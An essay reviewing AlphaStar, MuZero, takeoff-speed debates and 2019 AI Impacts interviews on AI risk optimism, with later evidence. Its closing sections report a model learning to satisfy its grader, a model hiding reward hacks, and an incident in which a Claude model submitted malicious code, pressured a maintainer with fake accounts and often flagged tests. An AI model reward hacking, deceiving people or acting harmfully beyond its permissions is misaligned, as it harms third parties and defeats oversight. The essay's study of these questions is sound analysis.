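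AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded human games, then improved by reinforcement learning against other agents. The second stage is difficult because StarCraft has no single best strategy. In an example from #73, Stalker units beat Void Rays, Void Rays beat Immortals, and Immortals beat Stalkers. An agent that practises only against itself can cycle through such strategies forever, forgetting old counters as it learns new ones.

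DeepMind's answer was a league, which keeps copies of earlier agents as opponents:

- Three main agents, one for each of the game's three races, play past and present members of the league, and most often those they lose to.
- Three main exploiters play only the current main agents. They find weaknesses, which the main agents then learn to cover.
- Six league exploiters play the whole league and find weaknesses that its members share.

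DeepMind periodically reset the exploiters to an agent trained only to imitate people, so that they would find new strategies. After 44 days the league had produced almost 900 distinct players. In anonymous online games the final agents placed above 99.8% of ranked human players.

AlphaStar owed much of its skill to imitating humans. Imitation alone put it above 84% of players. In a smaller experiment, an agent trained without any human data had a rating of 149, worse than the easiest opponent built into the game, while one that made full use of human data reached 1,540. The system was very good at refining human strategies, but this is poor evidence that it could have invented them.

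A blogger who writes as orthonormal made a related complaint in *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do all the intellectual work people can). Strong human players scout what the opponent is building and change their plans accordingly, but AlphaStar mostly carried out one of a fixed set of plans. Orthonormal thought this was because it lacked causal reasoning, and that known RL methods could not supply it. Christiano replied in the comments that causal reasoning is just another kind of computation, which training could in principle find. He added that AlphaStar's network had only about 80 million parameters, and guessed that competing with a human would take a trillion to a quadrillion.

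Later matches gave some support to both sides. A newer version of AlphaStar won four of five games against Serral, the 2018 world champion, and orthonormal withdrew a claim that DeepMind had given up on beating the best players. In the game it lost, however, AlphaStar kept building units suited to stopping an early attack while Serral's late-game army destroyed them. According to another commenter, a streamer at the same event beat it seven games to three and had largely worked out its habits by the end. Vinyals and colleagues had acknowledged that their online test did not directly measure how well AlphaStar would perform against opponents who played it repeatedly.

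Such failures show gaps in what AlphaStar had learned, but not that similar training would never fill them. Nicholas, who summarised both items for #73, agreed with Christiano in principle, but also thought that progress in games was becoming a worse guide to progress towards AGI, since AlphaStar's main innovation, the league, seemed quite specific to StarCraft. In a later review, orthonormal extended the diagnosis to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Events since then favour Christiano. If METR is right, large language models now speed up AI research considerably, and it is hard to see how they could do that without some grasp of cause and effect.

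### How MuZero plans

AlphaStar did not look ahead by searching through possible moves. Programs that do so had usually needed the rules of the game or a simulator, which most real problems lack. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, removed most of this requirement. MuZero learns three functions:

s⁰ = h(recent observations)
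(rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)
(pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ).

The function h turns recent screens or board positions into a hidden state s⁰, a block of numbers. The function g takes a hidden state and a possible action a, and predicts the immediate reward r and the next hidden state. The function f takes any hidden state and estimates which actions look promising (p) and how well the game will go from there (v).

To choose a move, MuZero builds a tree of imagined futures. Each simulation starts from the current state and follows actions that have looked good so far or that the search has rarely tried, until it reaches a state outside the tree. MuZero adds that state, estimates its value, and uses the estimate to update the estimated value of every action along the path. It runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games, then favours the move it tried most often.

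To train, MuZero runs its model along the actions taken in a stretch of recorded play. It adjusts all three functions so that their predictions match the rewards received, the later results, and the choices the search made. MuZero still receives a list of legal moves for the current position, but not for the positions it reaches within the search.

In Go, MuZero slightly outperformed its predecessor, AlphaZero, which was given the rules of the game. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was about 20 times that of human testers, and it beat the previous best program, R2D2, in 42 of them. It scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare and human testers scored 4,753.

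A reader's comment under #75 called MuZero a smaller step than it looked. Programs that learn a model of the world should need less data and be able to reuse the model for new goals. MuZero gives up much of the second advantage, because its model predicts only what matters for the reward it trained on. The commenter was roughly right about data use in the main Atari result, which took 20 billion frames of play against 37.5 billion for R2D2. A version that needed only 200 million frames easily beat programs that learn no model, but Schrittwieser and colleagues did not compare it with other model-based programs at that scale.

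The commenter also said that MuZero plans only five steps ahead, which confuses search depth with a training setting. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) ran the model forward five steps during training. The search has no such limit, because each simulation continues until it leaves the existing tree, and they reported search depth separately. In Go, searching for 50 seconds instead of a tenth of a second raised MuZero's rating by more than 1,000 points, about the gap between a strong amateur and the strongest professional.

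The commenter had a better case on Atari, where the trained program played well with almost no search and did not improve beyond about 100 simulations per move. Search still mattered during training. When the researchers replaced it with a standard method that uses no planning, the program learned Ms. Pac-Man more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

### Passing through the human range

Neither game shows how long AI will stay near human level before passing it. Chess computers took more than forty years to get from beginner level to beating the best players. That is surprising if the gap between an average person and a genius is tiny compared with the range of possible minds, because AI should then cross it quickly. Matthew Barnett offered two explanations in a post that Flo summarised for Alignment Newsletter #72.

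The first explanation is that people share a design but differ in how many small parts of it are broken, for instance by harmful mutations. A machine with one broken part can perform far worse than an almost identical machine. The second is that people learn about equally well but differ in how much they have practiced. The version of AlphaGo that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol had played around 2,000 times as many games as he had. If the second explanation is right, how fast AI passes through the human range depends largely on how fast developers can add practice, which is very fast. AlphaStar went from the top 16% of players to the top 0.5% in 27 days of league training.

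Barnett's other post in #72 defended continuous takeoff, the view that AI capabilities will grow in line with past trends and that no project will suddenly leap far beyond its predecessors. He stressed that this growth need not be slow. Image generators, for example, had improved rapidly but incrementally over five years. Even an AI that improves itself could fit the definition if each round brought a modest gain. Continuous progress would not keep power evenly spread, since small leads can compound, as western Europe's technological lead did when it conquered much of the world. If progress is continuous, people can deal with many problems as they arise, whereas a sudden leap would force them to rule them out beforehand.

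Flo worried that the definition was too broad to be useful. A self-improving agent might grow slowly enough to count as continuous and still be very hard to deal with once deployed, especially if its developer was well ahead of everyone else. Forecasters also disagree about what would count against continuity. In a conversation with Christiano in late 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, said that EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero, would falsify Christiano's view of gradual progress if it was genuine. Two weeks earlier, Yudkowsky had counted another result as slight evidence for that view.

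The compute data support Flo's objection. Under the old trend, training compute would have grown roughly sixfold in the five or so years from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, but it grew 300,000-fold. This was a sharp break from the past trend, though many successive projects contributed to it and none made the whole jump alone. Barnett's definition combines these two tests, a break from trend and a jump by a single project, which give different results here. Neither test measures how much time people have to notice and fix a problem before the next system arrives, and that time determines whether they can safely wait for problems to appear.

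## The AI Impacts conversations with optimistic researchers

Whether people will have time to notice and fix problems was also a central issue in four conversations that AI Impacts held in 2019. Asya Bergal and Robert Long took part in all of them. They spoke to Shah on 6 August, to Adam Gleave, a doctoral student at the same Berkeley centre, on 27 August, and to Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on 5 September. The fourth was with Paul Christiano, and AI Impacts published Bergal's short account of it, *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, on 11 September.

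Bergal told Gleave that AI Impacts had been talking to people who were more optimistic about AI than many in the field, so the agreement among the four doesn't show how common their views were. In the comments under *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, AI Impacts explained that it had not planned to publish the conversations, which may be why the speakers were so willing to offer rough numbers. Shah summarised all four conversations, including his own, for issue #80 of the Alignment Newsletter. His summaries can be checked against the transcripts, and Gleave's transcript gives a considerably different impression of his views than the summary does.

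### Four cases for optimism

Christiano started by assuming that things would probably go well. Developers will try to build AI that does what they want, and few things can each reduce the future's expected value by a tenth, because otherwise hardly any value would be left. He then weighed two arguments for doom. The first is that developers cannot tell a well-meaning system from a hostile one, because the hostile one also behaves well until it is strong enough for a treacherous turn. The second is that they cannot select systems for "doing the right thing" without a precise concept of it.

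Christiano thought any one of several "saving throws" (a role-playing game term for dice rolls that avert harm) would be enough to prevent doom. There may be no problem at all, a little effort may solve it, or people may agree not to build dangerous systems. If three independent saving throws each had a 50% chance of working, the chance of doom would be 12.5%. They are probably not independent, however, because a sudden leap in capabilities would leave less time for both repairs and agreements. Christiano estimated that AI risk reduced the future's expected value by about 10%, and that a concerted effort by longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future, could halve the loss.

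He also thought the failure to solve alignment so far was weak evidence that it was unsolvable. Researchers usually solve clean algorithmic problems within ten years or prove them impossible, and even a proof of impossibility could help persuade people not to build dangerous systems. Shah agreed about clean problems but did not think alignment was one, since nobody could state it without vague notions such as "trying to do something".

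Shah's own optimism depended mostly on AI progress being gradual. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), he argued that AI systems would fail in smaller ways before they could cause extinction, and that researchers would learn from those failures. He thought an AI could hardly wipe people out without deceiving them, and he would be very surprised if nobody had caught an earlier system attempting deception. Like Olah, he expected more capable systems to use more human concepts, which would make them easier to inspect. He also doubted the usual picture of an AI as a goal plugged into a general intelligence, because systems trained by reinforcement learning seemed to him more like collections of rules of thumb.

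He thought mesa-optimizers could appear. He gave a 30–40% chance that developers would build AGI within two decades using roughly current techniques, and a 70% chance that such an AGI would be something like a mesa-optimizer. Together, these estimates imply about a one in four chance of a mesa-optimizing AGI by 2039.

Shah put the chance that things would go well without further work by longtermists at about 90%. The figure covers only extinction caused by an AI that works against people. It leaves out a world in which people gradually hand the economy over to AI systems and lose control without any deception, which Shah considered possible. He was far more worried about AI jumping from below human level to far above it within a week. He put the chance of doom in that case at 70%, perhaps more, though he trusted this number less than his others. If both figures are right, he gave such a jump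 at most about a 14% chance, because 70% of 14% is about 10%, the entire risk left by his first estimate.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson argued from the history of innovation that most progress consists of many small improvements. He said that "lumpiness", the share of progress that comes in big jumps, is low in every field for which he had data. Citations are spread across papers in much the same way in all academic fields, and a graph of the best locomotives over time is fairly smooth. He expected intelligence to be similar, with many tools that are each useful for some tasks. He thought the main human advantage over chimpanzees is the ability to accumulate culture, which needed only modest changes to the brain.

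Lumpiness matters because it determines how much warning people get. If human-level AI is 200 years away on average but could arrive all at once in any year, there is a 0.5% chance of it next year, which would justify some preparation now. If it will arrive through thousands of small steps, the chance next year is close to zero. Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and compared preparing for it now to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. He thought a hundred people thinking about the problem in the abstract would probably be enough, and perhaps ten. He was more concerned that people who think about the future gave so much of their attention to AI risk, and that a hundred thousand "fans" predicting doom too early would teach the public to ignore later warnings.

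Gleave was the least optimistic of the four. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019), he gave about a 10% chance that the problem is as hard as a caricature of MIRI's view implies, in which any system not designed from mathematical principles is unsafe. He gave a 20–30% chance that developers would solve it by default, and thought safety research might make a difference in the remaining cases. He was optimistic mainly because he thought the arguments for catastrophe left out a step. To destroy humanity, an AI would have to outsmart everyone working against it. Those people would know a lot about how it worked, and it might start without property or legal protection.

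Gleave also gave a 60–70% chance that advanced AI would pose a significant risk of harm without additional safety efforts. Shah's summary leaves this number out. It is less alarming than it sounds, because posing a risk is not the same as causing a disaster, and Gleave expected things to turn out reasonably well even without a safety community. But it shows how little the headline figures have in common:

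| Researcher | What the estimate measures | Without extra effort | With extra effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Share of the future's expected value lost to AI risk | about 10% | about 5% |
| Shah | Chance that AI causes extinction by working against people | about 10% | no figure |
| Gleave | Chance that advanced AI poses a significant risk of harm | 60–70% | 30–40% |

Hanson gave no probability of harm.

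### Common ground, and a researcher from MIRI

Shah identified three points on which the four agreed. They found the traditional arguments for AI risk unconvincing and sudden leaps unlikely. They expected the problem to become easier once researchers had seen more powerful systems. They also expected machine learning researchers to work on it as evidence accumulated.

The researchers disagreed about how soon and how much to act. Shah gave AGI an even chance of arriving within 20 years, while Hanson expected it to take one or several centuries. Christiano thought work by longtermists could save 5% of the future's value, whereas Hanson thought most early effort would be wasted. Gleave wanted more safety research mainly because AI researchers seemed to prefer impressive demonstrations to reliable engineering. Shah and Hanson also drew different conclusions from the role of culture. Shah thought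 most human tasks depend on a few basic abilities, such as absorbing culture, so once AI approaches human level in those, it could quickly overtake people at many tasks, even if the underlying progress is smooth.

The pessimism the four were answering came largely from MIRI, Shlegeris's employer. If inner alignment failures are as hard to fix as he suggested in his question-and-answer session on 19 November 2019, the warnings Shah expected might come without a usable remedy. Christiano described much the same division, in which machine learning researchers expect to try many things until something works, while MIRI expects trial and error to produce only solutions that appear to work.

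Shlegeris's session did little to settle the matter. He was speaking for himself, and MIRI kept most of his technical research private by default, so outsiders could not judge whether its approach was doing any better. He also said that he would probably not work on AI safety if he thought AGI had less than a 30% chance of arriving within 50 years, so he and Hanson might have agreed about what to do if they had agreed about when AGI would arrive.

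### Objections and replies

In the comments on #80, readers objected to Christiano's opening argument. Suppose half of all possible worlds are "fragile", with 100 separate dangers that each remove 10% of the remaining value, and half are "robust", with no such dangers. A fragile world keeps 0.9¹⁰⁰ of its value, about 1/38,000, so almost all expected value lies in robust worlds. A defender of the argument concluded that people should act as if they lived in a robust world. But the chance of living in a fragile one is still 50%. One reader compared the reasoning to falling from a 90-storey building, where most of the remaining value lies in the unlikely case that there is a net below, but that does not make a net more likely.

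The objection succeeds against anyone who takes the argument as reassurance. Even as advice, the argument is incomplete because, as another reader noted, people have no reason to act if the world will turn out well whatever they do. Effort matters most where it can reduce a danger. Christiano's estimate does not depend entirely on the opening argument, since the saving throws support it separately. However, a 10% loss of expected value is not the same as a 10% chance of catastrophe.

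Another dispute concerned what developers will do when they notice a problem. A commenter on #80 argued that machine learning has a culture of applying random fixes until something seems to work. Shah offered fairness as a counterexample, since a great deal of research followed once researchers noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly. He thought it was right to keep using the systems in the meantime because their benefits outweighed the harm. This example shows that researchers respond to visible problems, but not that they fix the causes. In Google's training run, only the symptom improved, since the model mentioned its hacks less without hacking less.

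In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Shah described a practical obstacle to deeper repairs. He said that a model such as Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints at once, and that a change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly interfere with others. Developers trying to fix an underlying cause may therefore have to reopen many other problems, which makes a narrow patch more tempting.

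Competition could add to that temptation. Shah was less worried about it than most researchers, because a company or country that causes extinction by rushing is destroyed too. Suppose racing would secure the lead, and a company values a future it leads at 101 and one a rival leads at 100. Racing is worthwhile only if it adds less than about one percentage point to the risk of extinction. But if the company values leading at 200, racing is worthwhile at any added risk below 50%. Shah accepted that a large gap like this is an exception, and said he would also worry more if some developers did not believe in the danger.

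Small risks can also add up, since ten companies that each accepted an extra 1% risk would together add almost 10%. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, expected economic models to confirm that under enough competitive pressure, perhaps in a war, people would delegate to an AI despite a serious risk of catastrophe, leaving humanity as a whole worse off. Shah's argument works best when winning the race is worth almost nothing and everybody sees the risk, but Gleave already saw political pressure in the United States and China to treat AI as an arms race.

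Shah disagreed most strongly with Hanson's claim about agency. In economics, a principal, such as an employer, delegates work to an agent whose interests differ and whom the principal can't fully observe. The agent can then earn "agency rents", which are extra gains from knowing or doing things the principal doesn't see. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that Christiano's fears did not fit the large literature on these relationships. He told AI Impacts that this literature does not find the problem to be worse when agents are smart. Shah thought it "crazy" to suppose that losses to a perfectly rational agent are bounded, and asked for papers. When a reader asked Hanson which models he had in mind, he replied with a link to a general literature search.

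Carlier and Davidson searched the literature and consulted several economists, but found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Nearly all models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. That assumption excludes cases like Stuart Russell's example, in which people ask a machine to reverse ocean acidification and it uses a catalyst that consumes a quarter of the oxygen in the air. The principal's loss is limited only when it knows the worst the agent can do, because it can then refuse to hire the agent.

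They also thought Hanson had misread Christiano. In Christiano's scenario, AI systems earn ordinary rents, accumulate influence, and use it against people after the delegated work is done. Models of agency cover the rents but not what the agent does with them. Hanson replied in the comments that there is much the principal does not know in real working relationships, and that anyone who thinks AI is radically different should build a model to show it. The request is fair, but so few economists have studied the relevant case that the lack of a model showing unlimited losses is poor evidence of a limit. Some researchers have begun to apply the framework. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) uses it to analyse scheming, in which AI agents secretly pursue goals of their own, and attributes the loss to hidden information and conflicting goals.

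### What would change their minds

The interviewees named evidence that would make them more pessimistic. Christiano mentioned signs that AI systems were becoming deceptive, in particular a treacherous turn that did no catastrophic damage. Gleave cited proof that inner optimizers exist, which nobody had yet provided. Shah said that historical case studies, or studies of how AI researchers handle problems, might change his view of whether researchers would fix problems unprompted.

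*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) came closest to addressing what goals a model learns in training. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted, so reinforcement learning had apparently taught the model to satisfy whoever scored it.

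This was not a treacherous turn, because the researchers created the conflict themselves and nothing in the result shows a model waiting until it had the power to act. The result also doesn't establish that the model runs an internal search, as a mesa-optimizer does. But a system that responds to what it believes its grader wants is more flexible than Shah's fixed rules of thumb, and it might behave badly wherever it thinks nobody is grading. Gleave would have reason to take inner optimizers more seriously, though the evidence comes from one training run without the safety training that a released model would normally receive.

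The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concerns actual harmful conduct. In a test that July, with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. In the institute's replays of the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks, even though the model often said such an attack would be harmful when asked separately.

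The incident more closely resembles Christiano's example, because a capable system deceived someone and acted against that person's interests without causing a catastrophe. For it to be a treacherous turn, the model must also have behaved well earlier because it was waiting for an opportunity, and the replays do not show that. The model probably knew it was causing harm, given what it said when asked. The incident is therefore evidence against the hope that a system that can recognise harm will avoid it, but it is weaker evidence of a long-term hidden plan.

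It also fits Shah's prediction that people would see deception before it was catastrophic. The harder part of his prediction is that they would then fix the cause. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but more often said they were being tested. Developers may have improved the models' behaviour, or the models may have become better at recognising tests, and the lower attack rate alone doesn't show which.

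Hanson's timeline has fared worst. The AI Futures Project expects AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, and even if that forecast is wrong by decades, a century would still be too long. His view of how lumpy progress would be has held up better, since progress has come through many successive systems, but the steps came much faster than he expected. Gleave gave only a 10–20% chance that small variations on current techniques would lead to AGI, and said he would raise it if more computation and data kept producing milestones, which they have. He also said that a shorter wait for AGI would make AI seem riskier to him.

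Their later estimates are hard to compare with those of 2019. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano said that failure to align AI made the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, which is about the same as his 2019 estimate or somewhat higher. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Paul Christiano*, in 2023 he gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future, with or without a takeover, within a decade of building powerful AI. The 2023 figures are probabilities, while the earlier ones are shares of expected value lost, so comparing 10% with 46% would greatly overstate any change in his views.

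Hanson remained confident, and Hanania reported in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that he put the chance of a fast AI takeoff ending the world below 1%. Gleave, by then head of the safety organisation FAR.AI, was still cautiously optimistic in Cognitive Revolution's *Full-Stack AI Safety* in September 2025. He thought that several imperfect layers of protection might together be enough, and that fully autonomous AI able to outcompete people might not arrive until around 2040. Shah went on to lead AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Wiblin contrasted Shah's view with the common one among safety researchers, that only an enormous effort is likely to keep AI from developing goals that conflict disastrously with people's own.
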